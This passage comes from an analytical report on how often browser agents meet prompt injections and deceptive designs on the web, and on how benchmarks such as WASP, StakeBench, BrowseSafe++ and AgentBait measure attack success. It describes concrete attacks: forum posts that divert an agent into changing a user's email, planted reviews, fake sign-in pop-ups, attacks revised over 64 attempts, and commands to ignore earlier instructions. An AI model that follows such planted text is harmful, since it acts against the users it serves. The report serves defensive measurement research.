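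All three companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and each report mentions its publisher's products, so the companies have a reason to choose striking cases and describe them in strong terms. There is less reason to doubt that the pages existed, because the companies published the addresses and others could check them. Two of Palo Alto Networks' four payment cases also appear in the other reports, one in each, so adding the lists together would count those cases twice. Pages that try to make agents pay may still be so few that different companies keep finding the same ones.

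### Pages that a browser agent read

BrowseSafe++, a test set that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, draws on a much larger collection of pages, which a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. Chen and colleagues do not name the agent, but it is likely Comet, since most of them work at Perplexity, which makes that browser. HUMAN Security, a company that helps website owners manage automated visitors, attributed 40.7% of the agent traffic it saw in August 2026 to Comet. Records from Comet would therefore cover a large part of agent browsing, though people may give other agents different tasks.

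Two filters picked out suspicious pages. The first was a classifier, based on a language model, that checked pages for injections. Chen and colleagues kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages it flagged. The second was a set of 25 text patterns, and they kept a sample of up to 3,000 matching pages a day. They then narrowed the collection in several steps.

| Step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Pages from the two filters | 1,152,315 |
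| Duplicates removed | 1,092,957 |
| At least four of six model votes for an injection | 58,036 |
| Private and real-world details replaced | 48,092 |
| Injection present in all four page representations | 33,561 |
| Final checks passed | 32,187 |

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each voted twice on whether each page contained a working injection rather than, say, a quoted one. Two models could get a page accepted if both voted yes each time, but one model could not do so alone.

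### What the 5.3% measures

The vote accepted 58,036 of 1,092,957 pages, or 5.3%. The denominator includes only pages that one of the two filters had already flagged as suspicious, so 5.3% is not the share of all pages the agent read that contained an injection. The 5.1% in Google's 2007 malware study has the same limitation.

Turning the count into a measure of exposure requires the total number of pages the agent read, which Chen and colleagues do not publish. The nearest public figure comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of Comet's users by researchers at Harvard and Perplexity. It covers hundreds of millions of queries between July and October 2025. However, one query may lead the agent to dozens of pages or none, and the two study periods overlap by less than two months.

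The rate of injected pages depends on the missing total of pages the agent read. With 58,036 injected pages, the rate would be 58 per million if the agent read one billion pages and about 6 per million if it read ten billion. It would equal the crawl's 8 per million at roughly seven billion pages, or 19 million a day.

The count is also uncertain. It omits injections that both filters missed and pattern matches beyond the daily sample. Because duplicates were removed, a page the agent opened a thousand times may count once, although every reading adds to the agent's exposure. But some of the accepted pages may be harmless. If the vote wrongly accepted just 1% of the harmless candidates, about 10,000 of the 58,036 would be false positives.

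Human reviewers could have estimated that error. In Nakibly and Babo's GitHub study, reviewers rejected nearly all the posts that a language model had labelled as attacks. Chen and colleagues had people inspect about a tenth of the pages at the rewriting stage to check the rewriting and whether the scenario was plausible, but they report no human check of the vote.

The published numbers put an upper limit on the deployed classifier's precision. If all 58,036 accepted pages and every duplicate came from the classifier, that would leave it with about 544,000 flagged pages. Even then, the vote confirmed less than 11% of them. A product may reasonably tolerate many false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, but it would be misleading to report the 603,000 flagged pages as attacks.

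### Where the injections were, and when

The collection is more useful for showing what kinds of pages an agent encounters injections on. The figures below cover the 32,187 pages that passed every check.

| Type of page | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 11,713 | 36% |
| Shared documents | 5,342 | 17% |
| Forums | 4,925 | 15% |
| Web apps | 2,326 | 7% |
| Video sites | 2,106 | 7% |
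| Social profiles and feeds | 2,030 | 6% |
| Code repositories | 1,389 | 4% |
| Marketplaces and checkout pages | 1,151 | 4% |
| Email | 651 | 2% |
| Search results | 554 | 2% |

About a quarter of the pages are shared documents, web apps or emails, many of which a public crawler could not open. Another 15% are forum pages, where visitors write most of the text, but user posts accounted for only 1.4% of injections in the crawl. The shares are approximate because the later steps removed nearly half of the accepted pages, and some types may have failed the checks more often than others.

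Marketplaces and checkout pages make up a small share, but Yang and colleagues found that 10% of the requests Comet users gave its agent were for shopping. Injections may therefore be relatively rare on the shops agents visit, although the crawl found raised rates on shopping sites. The comparison is only suggestive, because a shopping request may involve more or fewer pages than other requests.

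Attempts to steal data also seem more common in the captured pages than on the public web. Chen and colleagues assign this goal to 6,887 of the 38,675 attacked pages in the full test set. That total includes 6,488 injections from an earlier version that did not come from real browsing, and the published breakdown by goal does not separate them. Even if all 6,488 aimed to steal data, the other 399 would be 1.2% of the captured pages, compared with under 0.1% in the crawl. The two teams defined their categories differently, and data thieves have more reason to target documents and messages than pages that only a bulk crawler is likely to read.

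The dates provide less evidence about whether injections are becoming more common. After grouping identical texts and excluding those with conflicting labels, Chen and colleagues counted 13,500 distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025, 4,281 in the first quarter of 2026, 7,437 in the second and 3,761 in the third, up to 21 September. These swings could come from changes in the number of users, the classifier or the sampling as easily as from changes in attackers' behaviour.

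Chen and colleagues also report that the cumulative number of distinct combinations of attack type, goal and position on the page rose from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614. The rate of new combinations fell from about 21 per thousand distinct injections in late 2025 to 5 per thousand in the third quarter of 2026. By this measure, attackers are still finding variations, but most injections the agent encounters fit a pattern already in the collection.

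Capturing a malicious page also doesn't show that its attack works. When Chen and colleagues replayed a sample of injections from the test set unchanged against seven agents, the attacks succeeded in at most 4% of cases.

### How accurate the detectors are

Every count from telemetry depends on a detector, and detectors make errors. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen general-purpose or specialised models on 9,175 attacked pages and 9,175 clean copies, each as HTML, Markdown and an accessibility tree. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the sixteen overall, wrongly flagged 13.8 to 15.1% of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained, did better overall and wrongly flagged 1.35 to 7.4%, depending on the page format. It was most accurate on HTML.

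A detector with a low false-positive rate can still miss most attacks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, flagged just 1.4% of the clean HTML pages but found only about 11% of the injections. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25 to 30% of the pages. On HTML, it refused 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones, so a refusal is some evidence of an attack but doesn't establish one. Its false-positive rate on HTML was 6.5% among the pages it judged, or 23.6% if every refusal counts as a flag.

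Detectors can also distort the mix of attacks in a count. On Markdown pages, detection fell by only 4 percentage points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for injections that gave the model a new role, tried to change its preferences or advertised tools it could use. A count based on Markdown would therefore overstate the share of these explicit commands.

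The scores probably overstate how well the detectors perform. Captured pages entered the test set only if language models had recognised their injections in the vote, so the set contains few injections that such models tend to miss. BrowseSafe-Guard has a further advantage because Chen and colleagues trained it on pages that went through the same rewriting process as the test pages.

### Why small error rates ruin a count of rare pages

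Suppose an agent reads ten million pages, of which 80 contain an injection (the crawl's rate of 8 per million). The next table applies the error rates from Chen and colleagues' tests to those pages. The last two rows show the same detector, but the final row uses a stricter setting that the researchers chose to reduce false alarms.

| Detector and page representation | False-positive rate | Injected pages found | Harmless pages flagged | Real cases among flagged pages |
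|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 14.3% | 77 | 1,432,000 | 1 in 18,600 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | 7.4% | 75 | 740,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 1.35% | 78 | 135,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML, strict | 0.83% | 78 | 83,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

All four find nearly every injection, but almost all the pages they flag are harmless. Estimating the injection rate from the strict setting's flags would give about 8,300 pages per million, a thousand times the true rate in this example. For at least half of the flagged pages to contain injections, a detector could flag no more than about one in 125,000 harmless pages.

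Subtracting the expected false positives would not solve the problem, because the false-positive rate is too uncertain. BrowseSafe-Guard's rate of 1.35% on HTML comes from 9,175 clean pages, so chance alone could shift it by about 0.24 percentage points in either direction. That is 2,400 pages per million, 300 times the quantity to be measured. The clean pages may also not resemble ordinary pages, where the rate could differ by much more.

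Several filters in a row work better, if people check what remains. In the example, the strict detector would reduce ten million pages to about 83,000. Claude Opus 5.5, which flagged 4% of clean HTML pages and found about 80% of the injections, could then reduce these to roughly 3,400, of which about 62 would contain real injections. That assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, but 3,400 pages is fewer than Nakibly and Babo reviewed by hand. The cost is also manageable: Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard at about $0.18 per thousand pages, or $1,800 for ten million, whereas the large commercial models would cost between $190,000 and $1.8 million for a full pass. A company that runs a browser agent could apply this method to a random sample of the pages its agent reads, and publish the sample size with the number of injections found.

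## Controlled tests with injections placed on test pages

Crawls and telemetry record injections that agents might read, but they seldom record how agents respond. To measure those responses, researchers put injections on pages they control, give an agent an ordinary task and record its actions. Reported attack success rates range from under 1% to over 95%, and much of that variation comes from differences in test design.

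### How a test is built

A controlled test needs a website, a user task, an injection with a defined goal, and a check on the result. The website is usually a copy the researchers host themselves, with invented accounts and messages, so no real user can be harmed. The researchers can reset the copy so that every run starts from the same state. They can also inspect its settings and records after a run, which they could not do on someone else's live site.

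Researchers give the agent a simple user task, such as leaving a comment. They place the injection where an outsider could plausibly put text, and choose a goal that would leave a trace if the agent carried it out, such as a deleted post or a message to a stranger. After the run, a program compares the site's final state with that goal, or a language model judges the agent's answer and actions. Some researchers also run the task on a clean page to see whether the agent can do it without the injection.

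### One WASP case from start to score

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used copies of two sites, GitLab (a service for storing and discussing code) and the forum Reddit. The models tested are now old, but the design shows clearly how individual cases are combined into a percentage. The attacker has an ordinary account and can only post text, not change a page's layout or other people's comments. There were 21 attacker goals in total and two user tasks for each site. Pairing each goal with both tasks on its site gave 42 scenarios, and using two forms of injection in each scenario gave 84 cases.

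In one case, a user asks the agent to upvote a Reddit post, and the attacker wants to change the email address on the user's account. The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which receives the accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered elements. The harness has already logged in. The post contains a false reason to open another page, and the agent acts on it and clicks through to the account settings. It enters the attacker's address in the email field, saves the change and stops without returning to the upvote.

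Evtimov and colleagues score each run in three ways. They use a second copy of GPT-4o to classify whether the injection diverted the agent, based on the agent's reasoning and actions. A fixed rule checks the final state of the site, in this case the email address on the account. Another rule checks whether the agent did what the user asked. This run counts as an attack that the agent both started and completed, so it adds 1 in 84, or 1.2 percentage points, to each of the two attack success rates.

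In another case, the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the attacker wants it to make the user's profile public. The agent opens the profile page but doesn't change the setting, then returns to the original request and can no longer find the issue. The attack counts as started but not completed, and the agent doesn't post the comment either.

### Starting an attack and completing it

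Across the thirteen combinations of model and harness, agents started to follow the injection in 16.7 to 85.7% of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 0 to 16.7%. The table shows five of these combinations.

| Model and page representation | Started | Completed | User's task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree, with a warning about injections | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
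| GPT-4o, accessibility tree and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1, accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The agent with o1 started 72 attacks and completed 14. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability. Most of the attacker's goals took several steps, and the agents often clicked the wrong thing or drifted back to the user's task. In the published version, Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The user tasks in WASP are deliberately easy. The tested agents succeeded only 2 to 21% of the time on more ordinary tasks on the same two sites, without injections.

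A low completion rate from 2025 is therefore poor evidence that a model would resist an injection, and a more capable agent could do worse. The agent with o1 had by far the highest completion rate of the five. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues designed their own test set, WebTrap Farm, to account for how well each agent can do ordinary tasks.

The share of attacks started also doesn't reliably indicate the share completed. One of the two forms of injection diverted o1 in 98% of cases and reached the attacker's goal in 10%. The other diverted it in 74% of cases but reached the goal in 24%, so a researcher who measured only diversions would have misjudged which form was more dangerous.

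WASP has 84 cases, so o1's measured rate of 16.7% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 26%. The main results also assume that the attacker knows what the user has asked for, which someone posting on a public forum usually would not. When Evtimov and colleagues removed that knowledge, the share of attacks that Claude Sonnet 3.7 started fell from 50% to 32%, and the share it completed fell from 3.6% to zero. Both runs included the warning about injections.

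### Hostile reviews in an online shop

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a test set that uses a working copy of an online shop. The attacker controls only what a reviewer or seller could change, such as reviews, ratings and product details. Wang and colleagues wrote 13 attacks of this kind and adapted each to 12 product categories, for 156 cases. The figures below exclude another 108 cases that put the attack in the user's own request, which assumes a much more powerful attacker.

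The researchers tested two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times. Each row of the table therefore covers 468 runs.

| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
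| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

GPT-5 also judged whether each attack had succeeded. Human reviewers checked its decisions on a random half of the runs and agreed with 90.66% of them. That agreement is high enough to distinguish 42% from 69%, but the gap of less than one percentage point between the two BrowserUse rows is too small to be meaningful.

Wang and colleagues also recorded whose interests each attack harmed. Attacks on the user led to unwanted purchases, altered orders or disclosure of personal data. Attacks on sellers included biased reviews, false ratings and malicious cancellations. Attacks on the shop itself made the agent obey a fake official notice, skip a required procedure or get stuck in a loop.

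| Party harmed | Attack succeeded (NanoBrowser / BrowserUse) | User's task disrupted (NanoBrowser / BrowserUse) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 49.5% / 50.5% | 18.5% / 18.8% |
| Seller | 60.0% / 56.7% | 35.0% / 38.7% |
| Shop | 48.2% / 46.1% | 34.6% / 35.4% |

The rows overlap because every attack on a user or seller also harmed the shop in some way. The first row is the most worrying for users, because about half of these attacks succeeded but fewer than one in five runs visibly went wrong. Someone who asked for headphones and received them might not notice that the agent had picked the brand because of a planted review. A product team that monitors only task completion would also miss most of these cases.

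One of Wang and colleagues' smaller experiments shows how counting runs that never reach the injection can lower the measured attack success rate. Attacks that induce a purchase had a success rate of 70.8% against BrowserUse when it started at the shop's home page and 97.2% when it started at the injection. They inspected the runs and concluded that the agent often failed before it reached the injection. If it was equally susceptible in both conditions, it reached the injection in only about 73% of the runs from the home page. An agent that navigated better would reach it more often, so its measured attack success rate would rise even if it were no more susceptible.

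StakeBench covers 13 attacks on one shop. Wang and colleagues dropped many candidates during pilot runs and kept those that were realistic, distinct from one another and easy to score. The 41.67% success rate for NanoBrowser with GPT-5 therefore applies to these attacks, not to hostile reviews in general.

### Attacks shown in screenshots

Many agents work from screenshots, so researchers also test attacks that are visible on the screen. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups over images of ten real websites. Each pop-up looks like a routine notice, such as a request to sign in again. Its button starts a download, opens a fake sign-in page or opens a page that asks for a permission. Zhang and colleagues combined six pop-ups, three outcomes and ten sites to make 180 pages for each of two types of agent,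 360 in total.

The researchers call this visual prompt injection, a term earlier work used for pop-ups that openly told the agent to do something harmful. The pop-ups in this study contain no such instruction and could also fool a person, so they are close to deceptive design.

Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the buttons and fields on the page. Neither had a defence in the runs below.

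| Stage | Screenshots only | Screenshots and element list |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the attacker's page | 93.3% | 100% |
| Clicked or typed there | 93.3% | 84.7% |
| Completed the attacker's goal | 92.0% | 89.3% |

The last row can be higher than the one above it because it includes downloads, which start with a single click and involve no second page. The agent with the element list made the download in all 180 download runs. Without those runs, its completion rate is about 84%, almost the same as the share of runs in which it did anything on the attacker's page.

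In WASP, the best agent completed only a fifth of the attacks it started. In this test, nearly every agent that engaged with the attacker's page completed the attack, probably because the goal took only one or two more steps. The definition of success is also generous. It counts any text typed into the fake sign-in page, even if it is not a password, and any request for the file, even though a downloaded program does nothing until someone runs it.

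Zhang and colleagues then added defences. Most made little difference against the routine-looking pop-ups, although several had cut the success of older, openly worded ones to nearly zero. They trained a detector that blocked all the routine-looking pop-ups, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 77% for the other.

Images can also sway an agent without a pop-up. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues offered agents three packs of the same soft drink and added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular pack. That pack's share of the agents' choices rose from 10% to 77%. When the page also displayed a low rating for the pack, its share was 23%.

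### Recognising an injection and resisting it

Some test sets don't involve an agent. *BrowseSafe* (2025), the predecessor of BrowseSafe++, is a collection of 14,719 HTML pages for testing whether a model can tell pages with injections from harmless ones. It builds new pages around text from real websites, with personal details removed, and uses injections generated for the collection. Some pages also contain harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields. Across more than 20 models, accuracy averaged 90.2% on pages without such elements and 81.2% on pages with three, with harmful and harmless pages weighted equally. The collection covers only text, and its scores measure detection rather than what an agent would do.

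In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to judge whether a page contained an injection, then separately had them carry out a user's task on the same page. The models followed injections 11,035 times, and in 74% of those cases the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged and followed the same injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

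The 20% depends on a broad definition of following, in which the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even an unsuccessful one. Chen and colleagues also ran a different test, in which the attack had to achieve its whole goal, and unchanged injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 2% of tasks. The set-ups differ in other ways, but Evtimov and colleagues also found that agents started following injected instructions more often than they completed the attacker's goal.

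### Replayed and revised attacks

That second test covered 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++ and seven models. The first attempt used the page's original injection word for word, which in most cases came from real browsing. If the attack failed, Chen and colleagues reset the environment, revised the attack and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. A task counts as a success for the attacker if any attempt achieved the goal.

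The last two columns split the post-revision results by type of goal. Some goals only affect what the agent tells the user, while others require a change to data or settings.

| Model | First attempt, unchanged | Within 64 attempts | Goals requiring a change | Goals affecting the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.5% | 81.4% |
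| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.5% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.4% | 97.0% |

A model's rate on the original injections is almost useless for predicting its rate on the revised ones. Kimi K2 followed only six of the 1,024 originals, about as few as GPT-5.5, but had the highest rate after revision. Claude Sonnet 5 followed more of the originals than either model but had the lowest rate against revised attacks. A company that tested only on known injections could easily choose a model that is more vulnerable to revised ones.

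Some of the increase must come from repetition, because an agent does not behave identically every time. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

in 8 attempts: 1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 28%

in 64 attempts: 1 − 0.96⁶⁴ ≈ 93%

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite started at 4%. Repetition alone would raise that to about 28% after eight attempts and 93% after 64. The measured rate after 64 attempts was close to that estimate, at 93.55%, but it had already reached 78.91% after eight, so the revisions clearly mattered. For Kimi K2, which had a first-attempt rate of 0.59%, repetition alone would give about 31% after 64 attempts, but the measured rate was 95%. Replaying the original text 64 times would measure the effect of repetition directly.

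These agents were also competent enough to complete attacks, so they had little of the protection that incompetence gave agents in WASP. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, screening each page, and 194 attacks still changed data or settings. In 182 of them, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have seen it finished.

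### Present web content or a determined attacker

The first-attempt rates, 0.49 to 4.00%, are the closest available estimate of what happens when an agent encounters injections like those already on the web. The rates are low, probably because few of those injections were written for the specific agent and task. They also exclude most injections that detectors miss.

Based on the Common Crawl figures, ten million random pages would contain about 80 injections. If agents followed them at the rates in the first column, between zero and three would succeed. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the injections in that crawl differ from those in BrowseSafe++, but it suggests that random encounters are currently a small part of the risk.

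The 64-attempt rates instead estimate the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will find at least one attack that works for a given page, task and model. The attacker in this test gets feedback after every failure, and the user makes the same request each time. Someone who plants text on a public page usually has neither advantage, but they can open an account with the same product and practise in private.

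One success in 64 attempts also does not show that an attack is dependable, because the attempt that worked might fail against the next user. Zhang and colleagues allowed only ten attempts per page. To test dependability, they ran each revised page three more times and reported the results of those new runs. Against SnapGuard, the most effective defence they tested, the attack's success rate on the agent with the element list rose from 15.9% with the original pages to 80.6% with the revised ones.

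Revising attacks does not always have such a large effect. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on nine artificial websites and checked the state of the site to determine whether each attack had succeeded. Fixed attacks succeeded 15.24% of the time on average, and attacks that took account of earlier results succeeded 20.36% of the time. Part of the contrast with *BrowseSafe++* comes from how successes are counted. *ANGLER* appears to average over all runs, so each failed run lowers the rate, while *BrowseSafe++* counts an attack as successful even if it fails 63 times and works once. An attack that worked in 20% of independent runs would score 20% by the first method and, with eight attempts, 83% by the second.

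How well researchers revise their attacks also varies. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools rather than a browser, adaptive attacks that researchers designed by hand succeeded in only 2.1 to 5.6% of cases on three recent models. The researchers took this as a sign that their attacks were weak and that stronger ones were still to be found. A low success rate for adaptive attacks may mean either that the agent is robust or that the attacks were weak.

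### Why the rates cannot be ranked against each other

The main results so far, side by side, look like a league table.

| Test | What counts as success | Counted over | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | Agent starts to follow the injection | 84 cases | 16.7–85.7% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Site's final state matches the attacker's goal | 84 cases | 0–16.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | A model judges that the agent carried out the goal | 468 runs | 41.67–68.59% |
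| Zhang and colleagues, no defence | Download requested, text typed or permission given | 540 runs | 89.3–92.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed attacks | Goal achieved and still in effect at the end | Runs on nine sites | 15.24% on average |
| Chen and colleagues, unchanged | Goal achieved on the first attempt | 1,024 tasks | 0.49–4.00% |
| Chen and colleagues, revised | Goal achieved at least once in 64 attempts | 1,024 tasks | 30.66–95.41% |

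The o1 agent of 2025 has a lower rate in the table (16.7%) than NanoBrowser with GPT-5 (41.67%), but it was not necessarily more secure. The two agents faced different attacks on different sites, and attacks on the o1 agent often failed because it could not carry out the attacker's instructions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be soundly compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They write mainly about jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, but say the argument applies more widely. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a flaw that enrolling more patients would not fix. Comparing WASP's completion rate with a rate that counts any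 success in 64 attempts is the same kind of error.

GPT-5's attack success rate varied widely between tests. It was 41.67% or 52.99% in StakeBench, depending on the agent, and 26.3% in *INFUSE* (2026), a test set for AI agents in general. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public competition, GPT-5 was among the models that carried out the harmful action only 1 to 3% of the time. The competition's attack success rate divides successful attacks by all conversations, including those in which the participant never submitted an attack. A successful attack also had to pass every check that applied, and some scenarios required the agent to hide the injection from the user.

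The same runs can produce different attack success rates depending on how they are scored. *INFUSE* scored its runs with both a language model and fixed rules, and the average rate was 19.6% with the language model and 15.4% with the rules. *Render Before Reading* (2026) defines a strict success, in which the agent completes the attacker's action with the right details, and a relaxed success, which also includes failed attempts at that action.

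The agent's standing instructions also affect the results. With the default instructions in that study, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. The researchers found in the records that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. To avoid mistaking hesitation for resistance, they told it to act without asking for clarification. This is sensible for studying the model, but the resulting attack success rate would not apply to a product that stops to ask.

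The choice of attacks affects the measured success rate at least as much. In StakeBench, attacks succeeded in 71 to 79% of runs when they pushed a product from the category the user wanted, but in only 28 to 31% when they pushed an unrelated product. A benchmark with more attacks of the first type would produce a higher rate for the same agent. No benchmark draws its cases at random from the attacks agents face in real use, so its average success rate has no clear meaning outside the benchmark.

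Comparisons within one test are much safer, provided that only one thing changes. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with and without the BrowseSafe-Guard detector, keeping the tasks, the checks and the search for attacks the same. The detector lowered the attack success rate from 4.00% to 1.37% on the first attempt, from 78.91% to 60.35% within eight attempts, and from 93.55% to 84.18% within 64. This is a reduction of about two thirds for unchanged injections, but only a tenth for an attacker with 64 attempts. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed on clean pages from 97.85% to 91.21%.

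## Controlled tests with deceptive designs and social engineering

Deceptive designs include pre-ticked boxes for travel insurance, countdown timers and forms with an unnecessary field. These contain no text addressed to AI systems, so a phrase search like the one by Khodayari and colleagues would miss them. Deceptive designs also work on people, so researchers can give people and agents the same test.

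Failure is harder to define when a page contains no instruction for the agent to obey or ignore. An agent that buys the kettle at the top of the search results may have been manipulated or may have made a fair choice, so researchers have to decide in advance what counts as manipulation, and they draw the line in different places. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) requires an intent to deceive, which rules out ordinary advertising. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) studies shops in which every price and rating is true and only the order, prominence and timing of the information favour certain products. At the other extreme, *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests outright fraud.

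### Fake checks, prizes and deadlines

Wu, Hong and colleagues combined five pretexts with four goals in attacks they call AgentBait. The pretexts were a trusted sender, urgency, the claim that most people have already complied, a reward, and an extra step that looks like part of the task. The goals were to make the agent grant a permission such as camera access, download an untrusted file, disclose personal details, or disclose more sensitive information such as a bank card number.

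Each of the 20 combinations had five versions in each of five settings (online shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email). The researchers ran the resulting 500 test cases on five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's log contained the harmful step, such as typing the test card number into a form. On average, 67.5% of attacks succeeded, with little difference between agents (62.6% to 72.0%).

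The five versions varied what the agent knew and what the user wanted. In some, the agent's background information contradicted the page, for example by giving a bank's real address when the page used a lookalike. The harmful step could conflict with the user's request, seem to fit it but go beyond it, or match it.

| | Step conflicts with the request | Step seems to fit but goes too far | Step matches the request |
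|---|---|---|---|
| Background contradicts the page | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Background does not contradict the page | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not an attack |

Facts that exposed the trick lowered its success rate by only two or three percentage points, whereas a conflict with the requested task lowered it by almost 20. The agents seem to have checked each step against the task much more than against the facts they had.

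A smaller experiment supports this. The researchers added extra fields to the end of a course registration form, and the attack succeeded in 55.0% of runs with no accompanying text. The success rate rose to 78.4% when text presented the fields as the next step for the same course, and fell to 48.4% when the text was about a different course. Even when the text called the fields optional, the rate was 65.0%.

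Refusals accounted for 72% of the failed attacks and were most common when the page requested identity or card numbers. Attempts to obtain such data succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for attempts to obtain permissions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

Wu, Hong and colleagues also built a defence called Supervisor, which reviews each planned step before the agent takes it. It checks the page against the background facts, and checks the step against the actions and data the user's request calls for. Supervisor cut the attack success rate by 78.1%, to roughly 15%. On 500 ordinary tasks, it lowered the completion rate from 81.7% to 79.0%. The next best defence, AGrail, cut the attack success rate by 63.9% and lowered the completion rate to 72.4%.

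Supervisor had an advantage in this test because the researchers built the cases around the same two kinds of conflict it checks for. The prompts also supplied the facts it needed. Few real users would tell an agent in advance that a job application requires no identity number. The researchers studied 50 attacks that got past Supervisor and found that vague requests were one cause. If the user had only said to complete a form, Supervisor could misclassify a malicious field as legitimate.

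### Designs switched on one at a time

For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), Ersoy, Lee and colleagues built an online shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal with 14 deceptive designs that they could switch on separately. They ran six agents with GPT-4o on 88 pairings of a task with a single design, three times each. On average, the agents fell for the design in 41% of runs.

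| Agent | Deceived, task done | Deceived, task failed | Not deceived, task done | Not deceived, task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 31.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| BrowserUse | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 3.8% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

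Agent-E and WebArena look the safest, with susceptibilities of 12.1% and 14.9%, but in about two thirds of their runs they avoided the deceptive design and failed the task. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 such runs by the three weakest agents and found that most had got stuck or never reached the deceptive part. Users want the task finished without deception, and all six agents did badly by that measure, succeeding in 13 to 22% of runs. In the AgentBait test, where simple pages made it harder to get lost, Agent-E with the same model fell for 70.6% of attacks.

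Li and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one product that met every requirement and was best on every preference. Each marketplace had a plain version and a version with eight steering methods, with identical products and prices. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the plain version and 17.3% of runs in the version with steering methods.

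The researchers then tested each method alone, in 60 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting. In the plain shop, the model bought the best product every time. Sponsored placement lowered that rate to 63.3%, biased ranking to 75.0%, late disclosure of the full price to 83.3%, and preselected extras to 90.0%. Discount labels, added obstacles, trust badges and scarcity messages each lowered it by less than seven points. With all eight methods active, the rate was 51.7%, so sponsored placement alone was enough to cause most of the drop.

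Sponsored placement affected what the agent bought as well as what it viewed. In a test by Li and colleagues, the agent opened one inferior product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought the product. When they moved it into a sponsored slot, the agent opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48.

*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of pairing to misleading charts. It changes only the chart and keeps the task, the available actions and the scoring fixed.

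### A pre-ticked breakfast

Suppose a user asks for a hotel room at under €120 a night and does not mention meals. On the payment page, a pre-ticked box adds breakfast for €9, and the agent pays without unticking it. An agent that reads the accessibility tree receives the checkbox's label and its state, "checked". An agent that works from screenshots sees a small tick above the total. Converting the page to plain text may keep the label but lose the tick.

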